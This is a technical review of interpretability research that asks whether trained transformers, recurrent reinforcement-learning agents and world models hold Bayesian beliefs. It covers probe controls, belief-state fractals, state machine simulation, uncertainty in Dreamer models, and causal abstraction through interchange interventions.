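Researchers fit the probe by choosing the matrix W and vector c that minimize the average squared error, leaving the network unchanged. They report either that error or R², the share of the variation in b that the probe accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average posterior.

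A readout can have a high R² even when the memory cannot track the posterior. The tiger memory that holds only the latest growl is an example. After exactly two growls, the best readout from this memory assigns "left" a probability of 0.85 if the latest growl came from the left and 0.15 if it came from the right. Its R² is 0.745 because the latest growl accounts for most of the variation in the posterior.

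A probe may also compute the belief itself instead of reading it from the network, and sometimes even a linear probe can do this. In the tiger problem, the log-odds, the natural logarithm of b ÷ (1 − b), equal 1.73 times the excess of left growls over right growls, so a linear probe for the log-odds would score perfectly on a raw recording of the growls. A useful test needs a process whose posterior is harder to compute from the observations.

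Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trace the use of linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016. They credit Hewitt and Liang, in 2019, with the warning that a probe's accuracy mixes what the activations encode with what the probe can learn by itself. Three controls help to separate the two:

- Scoring the probe on histories that played no part in the fitting shows whether it has memorised its examples.
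- Shuffling the targets, so that each history gets the posterior of some other history, shows how well the probe can score when there is nothing to find.
- Probing an untrained network, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much of the score comes from the inputs.

Probes can recover beliefs surprisingly well even from an untrained network. In one experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, on sequences of eight symbols, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before training. A network with random weights still carries information about its inputs, and in such short sequences a few recent symbols largely determine the posterior. After training, R² was at least 0.998. The evidence of learning is therefore the improvement over the untrained network, rather than a high score alone. Probes fitted to shuffled posteriors explained almost none of the variation at any stage.

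### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated their training data with a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

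An observer who knows these numbers starts with probability one third on each state. After seeing A, the observer's posterior is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, it becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). If B comes first and then A, the final posterior is (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). Unlike growls, the symbols cannot simply be counted, because the state may have changed between them.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy pulled towards one corner, and B and C do the same for the other corners. Each further symbol shrinks those copies again, so the possible posteriors form a fractal of copies within copies. Shai and colleagues could therefore draw, before training any network, the exact pattern that a probe should find.

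They then trained a small four-layer transformer, with a context of ten symbols, to predict the next symbol. The transformer never received the hidden states. At each position, it carried a 64-entry vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An affine probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The probe had only 130 free parameters, too few to have reproduced the pattern by memorising points for the 88,572 possible histories of up to ten symbols.

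The controls support this reading. When Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same. In another control, they kept every point of the fractal but assigned the points to the wrong histories. The probe then placed everything at the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no information about the target. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

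But experiments on Mess3 cannot show that the network encodes more than its next prediction. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × b(A), where b(A) is the posterior probability of the matching state. The next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the whole posterior. A network that predicts well must have this information in its final layer, since that layer produces the predictions. A linear readout of the posterior was still not guaranteed, because the network's output layer works with logarithms of probabilities.

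### Different beliefs, same next symbol

To separate beliefs from predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. If an observer knows that the first bit has just appeared, its value doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it does help predict the third. An observer who starts without knowing where the cycle stands can pass through 36 different posteriors over five hidden states, and many of these give the same probabilities for the next bit.

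In a transformer trained on this process, the probe failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. They then compared distances between decoded beliefs with distances between exact posteriors for pairs of histories, and found an R² of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 when they used next-symbol predictions instead of posteriors. The network had thus kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next symbol. Joining the layers gives the probe more inputs, which makes a good fit easier, but the probe's error also fell as the network's predictions improved, and a larger probe alone would not produce that trend.

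A recurrent network trained only to predict the next symbol may need to keep information that the next symbol doesn't depend on in order to predict later symbols well. If it discards the first random bit, it can't recover that bit when it must predict the third. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem showing that a recurrent network that predicts each next symbol as well as possible must retain everything in the past that bears on the entire future, and so must distinguish the causal states.

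The theorem does not carry over directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols and so need not store the whole belief in any one vector. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the layers at each position, taken together, must contain the belief. Good prediction also does not require the belief to be linearly readable. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the posteriors linearly. The linear form is therefore an empirical finding about what training tends to produce.

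### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Unlike Bayes' rule, attention does not update a belief step by step but adds up contributions from the earlier symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer reconciles the two on processes of the Mess3 type. They found that attention treats each symbol as a separate piece of evidence:

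belief after attention = prior + Σ [ Pr(present state | one symbol) − Pr(present state) ]

The sum runs over all the symbols so far, and each bracket is the correction that one symbol would justify if it were the only one seen. Older symbols count for less because the state may have changed since. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction from a symbol n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The trained network's attention weights fell off at this rate and hardly depended on which symbols had appeared.

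The sum is close to the posterior but not equal to it. The table applies the formula to one of the processes that Piotrowski and colleagues studied and gives the probability of the state that matches A. In this process, x is 0.15 and each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6.

| Symbols seen | Sum of separate corrections | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
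| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A long run of A | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overshoots because it counts each A as if it were the first. Under Bayes' rule, an A that the observer already expected changes the posterior less.

After the attention step, the activations form a fractal that matches this formula and differs visibly from the fractal of exact posteriors. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, transforms the first fractal into the second. Piotrowski and colleagues do not have a formula for this transformation. Their formula for the first fractal fits best when each state emits its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsens outside that range.

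The theory also predicted that some processes would require more than one attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights. If x is greater than one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's effect changes sign with every step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. Transformers with one head did perform worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

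These results suggest that a probe on the activations after attention could score well against the exact posterior before the network has finished computing it. The sum of corrections is also a linear function of the symbols and their positions, so a linear probe on the raw sequence alone could match the posterior at least as closely as the sum does. A probe on the activations must score higher than this baseline to show that the network has computed anything.

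### Beliefs about several things at once

A world with many parts has far more joint states than parts. Ten tigers, each behind one of two doors, can be arranged in 1,024 ways. But if the tigers are independent and each one's growls are evidence about that tiger alone, the probability of any arrangement is the product of ten separate probabilities, so an agent needs to store only those ten.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers store separate beliefs about independent processes instead of one joint belief. They ran five such processes and merged their outputs into a single symbol, one of 432, so the data did not mark the separate parts. A belief over the joint state varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for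 95% of the variation in the network's activations, but by the end 11 were enough. The joint form would have needed 135 by the same measure. The network stored the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions. Results were similar in a network four times as wide, which had more than enough dimensions for the joint form.

In a harder version, the experimenters sometimes replaced the symbol with a random one. This makes the five beliefs depend on each other, because a symbol that looks wrong for one process is probably noise and so gives little evidence about the other four. Keeping the beliefs separate therefore loses information, yet the networks compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations later expanded into more dimensions, and expanded more when there was more noise. At the early stage, a researcher who probed for each process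 separately would have found all five beliefs and could have missed that the network did not represent how they depend on each other.

These experiments are more about how a network arranges its beliefs than about whether it has beliefs beyond its next prediction. Shai and colleagues point out that each belief in their data corresponds to exactly one set of next-symbol probabilities, as in Mess3.

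Ehrlich and colleagues extended the idea to agents that respond to each other. They trained transformers on the symbols that simulated agents exchange, then probed for the beliefs an outside observer would form about each agent's hidden state. The agents themselves may hold no beliefs. They prove that the agents' hidden states remain independent in the observer's beliefs despite the interaction, as long as the agents' starting states are independent and the observer sees every symbol they exchange. In their main experiment, probes recovered the belief about each of two agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

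Hiding one agent's symbols gives the observer less information but requires a more complicated belief, because the two agents' states are no longer independent given what the observer has seen. In one set of simulated processes, the exact beliefs needed 8 dimensions when everything was visible and about 22 when one agent's symbols were hidden. The trained networks' activations went from 16 dimensions to about 27 on average. Probing these networks only for separate beliefs about each agent would miss part of the posterior.

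Ehrlich and colleagues also report a weakness of the probes, which sometimes picked out directions in which the activations varied little. The activations along these directions tracked the belief, but changing them had little effect on the network's predictions. To change the network's beliefs, the experimenters had to fit the reverse map, from beliefs to activations.

### The search in a real language model

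All of these experiments depend on knowing the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for beliefs in Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing the posterior. If the model holds a belief over three hidden conditions, some part of its activations should form a triangle, with each point a mixture of the corners. Levinson searched for such triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

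Levinson began with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. About 68 of these directions, called latents, were active at a time. Levinson grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional space and fitted a triangle or a larger simplex to the activity of each group. Thirteen groups fitted well enough to study further. For comparison, Levinson also formed groups of the same sizes from random latents, and three of these passed the same screening. On a small transformer whose five beliefs were known, the method found all five, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89.

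A triangle can appear even when the model does not represent a belief. For example, if one latent is active in first-person text, another in second-person text and a third in third-person text, together they may cover a triangle although the model never represents a mixture of the three kinds of text. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To check for it, Levinson tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than the best single latent did. If the latents merely tile the triangle, the best one should predict those probabilities just as well.

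Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either for points near the corners or for points in the interior, and two of the five passed for both. In the tabulated results, none of the random groups passed. Levinson then pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner and used another language model to judge whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. One group that had passed the prediction test also had the highest steering score, 0.419, only slightly above the best random group's 0.358. The other four groups that had passed the prediction test were not tested for steering, because too few of their corners had a description that the judge could recognise in ordinary text. "One out of 13" therefore partly reflects how few groups could be tested both ways.

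The remaining group has six latents, and its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. It is a weak candidate for a belief. The judge almost never recognised the second-person corner, even in text that Levinson had not altered. More seriously, the group passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, position in the triangle did better than the best latent for 16% of the words tested. This matters because an uncertain belief would lie in the interior, while a confident belief near a corner looks much like a simple category label.

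Even the groups that passed in the interior may not encode beliefs. Combining several latents can improve predictions just because each carries different information, and Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest predictive result. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them would require collections of text in which the hidden variable is known. Researchers could then run the same controls as in the small networks.

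### How the fitting hides the scale

Even if we know the posterior and a probe recovers it perfectly, it may still be unclear how confident the agent is. For example, one agent might store the log-odds that the tiger is on the left and open the right-hand door when this number passes 2.6. Another might store twice the log-odds and open the same door when its number passes 5.2. The two agents act identically after every history. After two more growls from the left than from the right, the log-odds are 3.47 and the posterior is 0.970. But the second agent stores 6.94, which gives a probability of 0.999 if we read it as log-odds.

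A probe can't detect this difference. If the probe turns the stored number z into log-odds wz + c, fitting it to the posterior gives w = 1 for the first agent and w = ½ for the second. The decoded belief is 0.970 in both cases, because fitting sets the scale. The same holds for the affine probes that Shai and colleagues used. Suppose a probe decodes beliefs from one network's activations a as Wa + c. If a second network's activations are Ma + d, where M is invertible, a probe with weights WM⁻¹ and constant c − WM⁻¹d decodes the same beliefs from them and gets the same score.

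The doubling may be only a change of units, like measuring a distance in feet instead of metres, but it could also come from a mistaken model. An agent that wrongly took growls to be 97% reliable, and stored ordinary log-odds, would also store 6.94 after a lead of two, and its posterior under its own model would be 0.999. If it also took the penalty for meeting the tiger to be 1,000 instead of 100, then with one decision left it would keep listening after one growl and open the door after a lead of two, just as the accurate agent does. So the same stored numbers and actions can belong to an accurate agent that stores doubled log-odds or to an overconfident agent that overestimates the penalty. The probe returns 0.970 for both because the experimenter computed its targets from the true model. This result shows that the agent has kept the information needed for the exact posterior, but not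 that the agent holds that posterior rather than one based on a mistaken model.

If the agent already predicts the next growl, its predictions could tell the two readings apart. After a lead of two, an accurate agent should give "left" a probability of 0.829, while an overconfident one should give it 0.969. The prediction has to come from an output the agent already has, because training a new output on real growls would set the scale again. Transformers trained on next-symbol prediction have such an output, and their training penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. An agent trained only for reward may have no such output.

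A researcher could also offer the agent a new bet, with a reward of 1 if the tiger is on the left and a penalty of 100 if it isn't. An agent with a belief of 0.970 would expect to lose 2.05, while one with a belief of 0.999 would expect to gain 0.90. This test works only if the agent can weigh new stakes without further training. Another test is to add a second kind of evidence, such as footprints that the agent has correctly learned point to the tiger's door 85% of the time. A left-pointing footprint should add 3.47 to the stored number if the agent uses stretched units throughout, but only 1.73 if it uses ordinary units and overrates growls.

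Some agents are too simple for any of these tests. If an agent hears only growls, makes no predictions and acts on a fixed threshold, nothing about it shows that its internal state encodes a belief of 0.970 rather than 0.999.

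## Comparing a trained agent with the Bayes-optimal agent, state by state

A probe decodes a belief from an agent's state, but it doesn't show whether the state holds anything else or whether the agent acts as one with that belief would. If a task is simple enough, researchers can build the Bayes-optimal agent for it and compare its states, updates and outputs with those of the trained agent. With this method, called state machine simulation, researchers have found agents that behave almost perfectly although their states are not equivalent to the Bayesian ones.

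### Translating one machine into another

A recurrent agent consists of two functions. Given the present state s and a new input x, g computes the next state and f computes the output. The Bayes-optimal agent has the same form, with the posterior, or a count that determines it, as its state. Call its functions G and F. The Bayes-optimal agent simulates the trained one if a single map φ, from trained states to Bayesian states, satisfies two equations for every input and every state that the trained agent can reach:

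φ(g(x, s)) = G(x, φ(s))

f(x, s) = F(x, φ(s))

The first equation means that updating a state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating. The second means that both agents produce the same output. The trained agent simulates the Bayes-optimal one if a map from Bayesian states to trained states meets the same conditions with the agents' roles exchanged. Simulation is similar to bisimulation but holds in only one direction.

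A map in one direction does not guarantee a map in the other, as four possible memories for the tiger problem show.

| What the agent remembers | Does the memory determine the posterior? | Does the posterior determine the memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Left growls minus right growls | Yes | Yes |
| Every growl, in order | Yes | No |
| The latest growl only | No | No |
| Nothing (the state never changes) | No | Yes |

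The complete recording fails in the last column because left–right and right–left lead to the same posterior, 0.5, but to different recordings, and no function can map one posterior to two recordings. So if translation works only from state to belief, the agent keeps the whole belief and something extra. If it works only from belief to state, the agent keeps at most part of the belief. That part may still be enough for the agent's purpose. For example, an agent loses no reward by not recording whether the tiger is asleep.

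Even if the trained agent and the Bayes-optimal agent can each simulate the other, this doesn't determine the scale of the belief, and neither does a perfect probe. The accurate agent with doubled log-odds and the overconfident agent that overrates the penalty would simulate each other perfectly, unless their outputs also included something like a prediction of the next growl.

With continuous states, researchers can only approximate the comparison. They feed both agents the same inputs, train a small network as the map φ from one agent's state to the other's, and compute two errors on fresh inputs. The state error is the average squared difference between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. The output error compares the two agents' actions, or the reward they earn, before and after translation. When φ maps the trained agent's state to the Bayes-optimal agent's belief,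 the state error is the error of a nonlinear probe. The method goes beyond probing by also mapping beliefs to states and comparing outputs.

It also tests updates less directly than the definition suggests. The second machine runs on its own inputs throughout, rather than continuing from a translated state. A small state error at every step therefore shows only that the updates agree on the sampled histories, and the result can depend on which histories are sampled. For example, the growl counter that sticks at 2 would pass perfectly on histories generated by the optimal agent, because that agent always opens a door before the fault can show.

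### Coin flips and slot machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues first applied the method to trained agents in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They studied meta-learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many short, randomly drawn tasks and learns to adapt within each one. Ortega and colleagues had argued in a 2019 theoretical paper that such training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour, and that the network's memory should come to track the sufficient statistics of the task. The claim about behaviour was easy to check, but testing the claim about memory required a way to compare the network's internal states with those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

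The comparison uses 14 tasks with known optimal solutions, each lasting 20 steps. In ten of them, the agent predicts the next observation, for example the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines with unknown payouts. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayes-optimal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails. After two heads and one tail, in any order, it gives heads a probability of 3/5.

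For each task, ten separately trained networks converged on behaviour almost identical to that of the Bayes-optimal agent. Translating network states into Bayesian states produced only small errors in both state and output, but translating in the opposite direction often produced output errors too large to ignore. Mikulik and colleagues concluded that structural equivalence held "to a large extent", which is generous because the test requires translation to work in both directions.

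They attribute this to the networks not having fully learned to ignore order. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but might put the network in two different ones. Twenty flips can produce 1,048,576 sequences but only 21 different counts of heads, so the network can make many distinctions that the Bayesian agent does not. Training does not penalise these extra distinctions as long as the predictions are right.

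The procedure may account for part of the failure. The networks' states had 64 or 512 dimensions, but the researchers compared only the two to four directions in which each state varied most, matching the number of dimensions in the Bayesian statistic. To insert a Bayesian state into the network, they used the learned map to set those directions and set every other direction to its average. After training, the kept directions covered 88% to 97% of the variation. If the output layer relied on some of the rest, the inserted state would give a wrong output even in a network that had discarded order completely.

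In the bandit tasks, untrained networks also had low state errors. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large random network tends to map each history to a different memory state, from which a flexible map can compute the posterior. Probes of untrained transformers have the same weakness. The untrained networks did not reproduce the structure of the Bayesian agents when the comparison included outputs.

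### Rewarding the agent for prediction

Five years later, in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different training signal would remove the surplus. They compared two agents. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units fed a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, called the bottleneck, which fed a small network that chose actions. One agent, a standard type called RL², learned everything from reward. In the other, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and only the action-choosing network learned from reward.

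The predictive agent's bottleneck holds the mean and variance of a distribution over latent variables. Training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the one from the previous step, so changing the distribution raises the loss unless it improves prediction enough to offset the penalty. An agent that changed its latent distribution only to record the order of two growls would incur the penalty without predicting any better.

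The tasks include the ordinary bandit, bandits whose payouts change over time, and the tiger problem with growls that are 80% or 70% reliable. In a harder version of the tiger problem, the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step. In another task, a cart must use noisy rewards to find a hidden goal on a track. The "oracle bandit" has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1, while the eleventh pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 identifies arm 3. The best plan is to pull the eleventh arm first, giving up some reward on that step, and then pull the winning arm to collect 5 on each of the remaining five steps.

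Kuo and colleagues generated the test histories with the Bayes-optimal agent and trained each kind of agent at least five times. The table gives the average state errors for the bottleneck, multiplied by 100.

| Task | State to belief, reward only | State to belief, predictive | Belief to state, reward only | Belief to state, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
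| Tiger, 80% reliable growls | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, 80% reliable growls | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

Both agents earned close to the optimal return in every task in the table except the oracle bandit. In the two tiger tasks, the reward-trained agent's state determined the posterior at least as well as the predictive agent's did, but the posterior determined only the predictive agent's state. The two agents nevertheless behaved much the same. With the moving tiger, their output errors were 2.19 and 2.39 from state to belief, and 2.01 and 1.99 from belief to state, in the same units. When the researchers replaced the reward-trained agent's state with the state predicted from the posterior alone, the agent's choices earned about as much as before, so whatever else the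 state contained had little effect on them.

In the ordinary bandit, the reward-trained bottleneck also lost part of the posterior, but the agent still did well. The bottleneck can drop whatever the current choice doesn't need because the recurrent layer before it stores the memory. The state-to-belief error in that recurrent layer was only 1.19. An agent can therefore behave near-optimally even if one of its layers holds more than the belief, as in the tiger tasks, or less.

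The predictive agent's success is also limited evidence because the agent keeps its memory in its recurrent layer, not its bottleneck. That layer did no better than the other agent's in the 80% tiger task, with belief-to-state errors of 28.31 against 24.95. The agent computes its compact belief afresh at each step from a memory that still carries history the belief does not need. The next bottleneck state depends on that memory, so the bottleneck does not strictly update itself. Belief-to-state errors also depend on how widely the activations vary, so they can be compared between agents only if the activations are on a common scale.

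The largest gap in the table is for the oracle bandit, where there was also a real difference in performance. The reward-trained agent learned to consult the oracle but did not use the answer consistently. The belief is simple, though. Along the optimal agent's path, the posterior goes from one tenth on each arm to certainty about one of them, so the task tests whether an agent can remember and interpret a number. The tiger tasks are a better test of graded uncertainty, and there the predictive agent had a clear advantage in return only in the hardest case, a moving tiger with growls that are 70% reliable.

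Kuo and colleagues also tested agents trained on that case, without further training, with growls that are 80% reliable. The predictive agent scored −15.9 on average, near the optimum, and the reward-trained agent scored −25.6. They attribute this to better representation, which is plausible. But it is not evidence that the predictive agent held the exact posterior in its new environment, since its training gave it no reason to learn that reliability can vary. With a tiger that stays put, the correct belief after a lead of two growls is 0.941 at 80% reliability, but an agent that still assumed 70% would hold 0.845. Such an agent would be too cautious, but might lose little reward as a result.

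### Does calling a variable a belief make it one?

The predictive agent's bottleneck has a mean and a variance, names that suggest a belief. Kuo and colleagues ran a version that kept the names and the architecture but removed the penalty on changing the distribution. In the oracle bandit, the state-to-belief error rose from 0.08 to 24.4, while the belief-to-state error stayed low, at 2.64. This is close to the case of a memory that never changes, since the researchers could predict the state from the posterior but could infer little about the posterior from the state. The output error from belief to state rose from 3.26 to 59.34. In the symmetric bandit with changing payouts, however, removing the penalty lowered the belief-to-state error from 1.09 to 0.45, so the penalty does not help in every case.

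*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* relies more heavily on calling the agent's internal state a belief. Its agent acts on μ, the intended belief, and Σ, the intended uncertainty. The pilot experiment uses a simplified recurrent agent instead of a full RWKV network. The agent must guess a hidden label, +1 or −1, from observations of the label with random noise added. The strength of the noise is also hidden and varies between episodes. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong guess, and −0.05 each time the agent waits for another observation.

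In this agent, μ comes from a running mean of the evidence, which is not enough to determine the posterior. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.5 gives the label +1 a probability of 0.731 after one observation and 0.982 after four. Together, μ and Σ can determine the posterior only if Σ reflects how many observations the agent has seen and how noisy they were.

The experiment measures returns and the calibration of the final guesses, but does not compare μ and Σ with the exact posterior. On the training range of noise, the agent with μ and Σ earned 0.919 on average and an agent with an ordinary recurrent summary earned 0.924. On stronger noise than in training, they earned 0.650 and 0.643 respectively. With three training runs, these differences are within the variation between runs. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between a guess's confidence and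 how often such guesses are right, was also nearly equal on the stronger noise, at 0.160 and 0.164. These results are equally consistent with an agent that uses Σ as a measure of uncertainty and one that treats μ and Σ as just a few more numbers.

One variant did push the agent's state towards the moments of the true posterior over the label, which the simulator supplied during training. Under noise stronger than in training, this lowered the return to 0.634 and raised the calibration error to 0.170. The paper attributes this to overspecialisation. A posterior that is correct for the training range rules out stronger noise, so an agent that carries it into a noisier environment treats weak evidence as strong.

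### World models with no exact posterior to check

Simulation requires a Bayes-optimal agent for comparison, and there usually isn't one for agents that learn from camera images. The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer family. Their world model, the recurrent state space model, combines a recurrent vector with a random latent variable. Two networks produce latent beliefs, which are distributions over this variable. The "posterior" network computes its distribution using the current image. The "prior" network predicts that distribution without the image, which lets the agent generate long imagined sequences of events and train its policy on them.

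The form of the distribution can prevent an agent from representing some beliefs. In the Dreamer versions that use a single Gaussian, the distribution has only one peak. An agent that is certain the tiger is behind one of two doors, but not which one, might have to centre its belief on the wall between them. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) replaces the single Gaussian with a set of samples, called particles, that can cluster in several places at once. Later Dreamer versions use discrete latent variables, which also avoid the single peak.

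Even where the form is suitable, the width of the latent belief may be wrong, and the error can help the agent earn a high reward. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard training method leads these models to overestimate how random the environment is. The overestimate helps the agents succeed by keeping them from trusting an imperfect model too much. An alternative with more exact inference did better in tasks where the real randomness mattered and about as well in the usual deterministic benchmarks.

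Engineers often train a separate set of networks to predict the next latent state, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the model has had too little experience of the situation. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this disagreement signals errors that build up during imagination. They trained models on four simulated robot tasks, five times each, with an ensemble of five predictors. From selected starting points, the models predicted 50 steps ahead. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's true body position with the one decoded from the latent state.

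When the models received images along the way, their predictions stayed accurate from familiar starting points and improved from unfamiliar ones. Without images, the errors grew steadily from both, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. It stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high and soon fell to the same level. The imagined sequences seemed to drift towards regions of latent space that were well covered in training. The predictors agreed there because they had learned what usually comes next in those regions, even though the robot was not in one of them.

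Disagreement may have fallen from unfamiliar starts partly because Berger and colleagues chose those starts for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar starts don't have this problem, because they were chosen for low disagreement. Chance alone would have pushed it up, but it stayed low while the errors grew. The evidence for the drift itself is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, and the researchers present the drift as an observation that still needs a formal account.

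The imagined rewards were also too high on average, probably because the regions a trained model predicts best are those where the robot performs well. Dreamer agents learn their policies from such imagined sequences. An engineer who monitored only the latent states and the ensemble would see the model's uncertainty fall as its predictions got worse. The researchers found the fault only because they could run the same actions in the simulator and check the robot's actual position.

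## Intervening on the supposed belief: causal abstraction and its limits

Suppose a network trained on the tiger problem stores two copies of the counter n, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. One copy determines the action, while the other is left over from training and has no effect on the rest of the network. A probe recovers the posterior equally well from either copy, and recording more of the network's activity cannot distinguish them because they always change together. To find out which copy the agent acts on, a researcher has to change one without changing the other.

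### Swapping the count

The usual way to do this is an interchange intervention, which takes the replacement value from the same network running on another history. Suppose researchers think the network follows the simple counter algorithm, which updates n after each growl, opens the opposite door once one side leads by two, and otherwise listens. In the base run, the agent has heard one left growl, so n is 1. In the source run, it has heard one right growl, so n is −1. The researchers copy the supposed counter from the source run into the base run, then play one more left growl.

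Without the swap, the count would reach 2 and the agent would open the right-hand door. With the swap, the algorithm's count goes from −1 to 0, so the agent should listen. If it opens the door anyway, the researcher may well have swapped the idle copy.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of histories. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It should be compared with a baseline, because some outputs will match even when the swapped component is idle. Suppose the counts in the base and source runs are independent, and each is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Swapping the idle copy changes nothing, so the agent acts on the base count while the algorithm acts on the source count. After a left growl, each opens a door in one third of cases. Both therefore open a door in 1/9 of cases and neither does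 in 4/9, so they agree in 5/9, or about 56%. An IIA of 56% is therefore no evidence that the agent uses the component.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

If interventions on the network and on the algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition with two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network L into states of the algorithm H. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

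τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Causal abstraction requires that intervening on the network, running it and then translating the result give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. State machine simulation has a similar requirement for ordinary inputs, which causal abstraction extends to states that a researcher has altered.

A variable of the algorithm need not correspond to a single neuron. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their outputs are equal exactly when the inputs match, so the pair can stand for "x₁ equals x₂", although neither neuron does so alone.

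Researchers often suspect that a variable is spread over a whole layer. They then use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the layer's activations as new coordinates and assigns some of these to each variable. A swap replaces only the chosen variable's coordinates, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into activations.

For example, a tiger network might have one unit for the number of left growls, L, and another for right growls, R. A suitable alignment map φ takes (L, R) to (L − R, L + R). Let the base history be left–right–left and the source history a single right growl. The base maps to (1, 3) and the source to (−1, 1). Replacing the base's difference with the source's gives (−1, 3), which φ⁻¹ converts to L = 1 and R = 2. The agent should now act as if it had heard one left growl and two right ones.

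Usually nobody knows the right map in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for one by gradient descent, adjusting φ but not the network's weights until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. However, the training rewards any map that produces the predicted outputs, whether or not it locates a variable that the network uses.

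### How an unrestricted map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The result covers interventions whose values come from runs on actual inputs, including runs with earlier swaps, which are the kind researchers use in practice. It rests on five premises:

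- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can still produce every possible output, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
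- The network solves the task.

The second premise is strong enough to exclude an agent whose entire state is the counter, because left–right and right–left would produce the same activations. But trained networks often keep more of the history than they need. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the premise almost surely, if we ignore numerical rounding.

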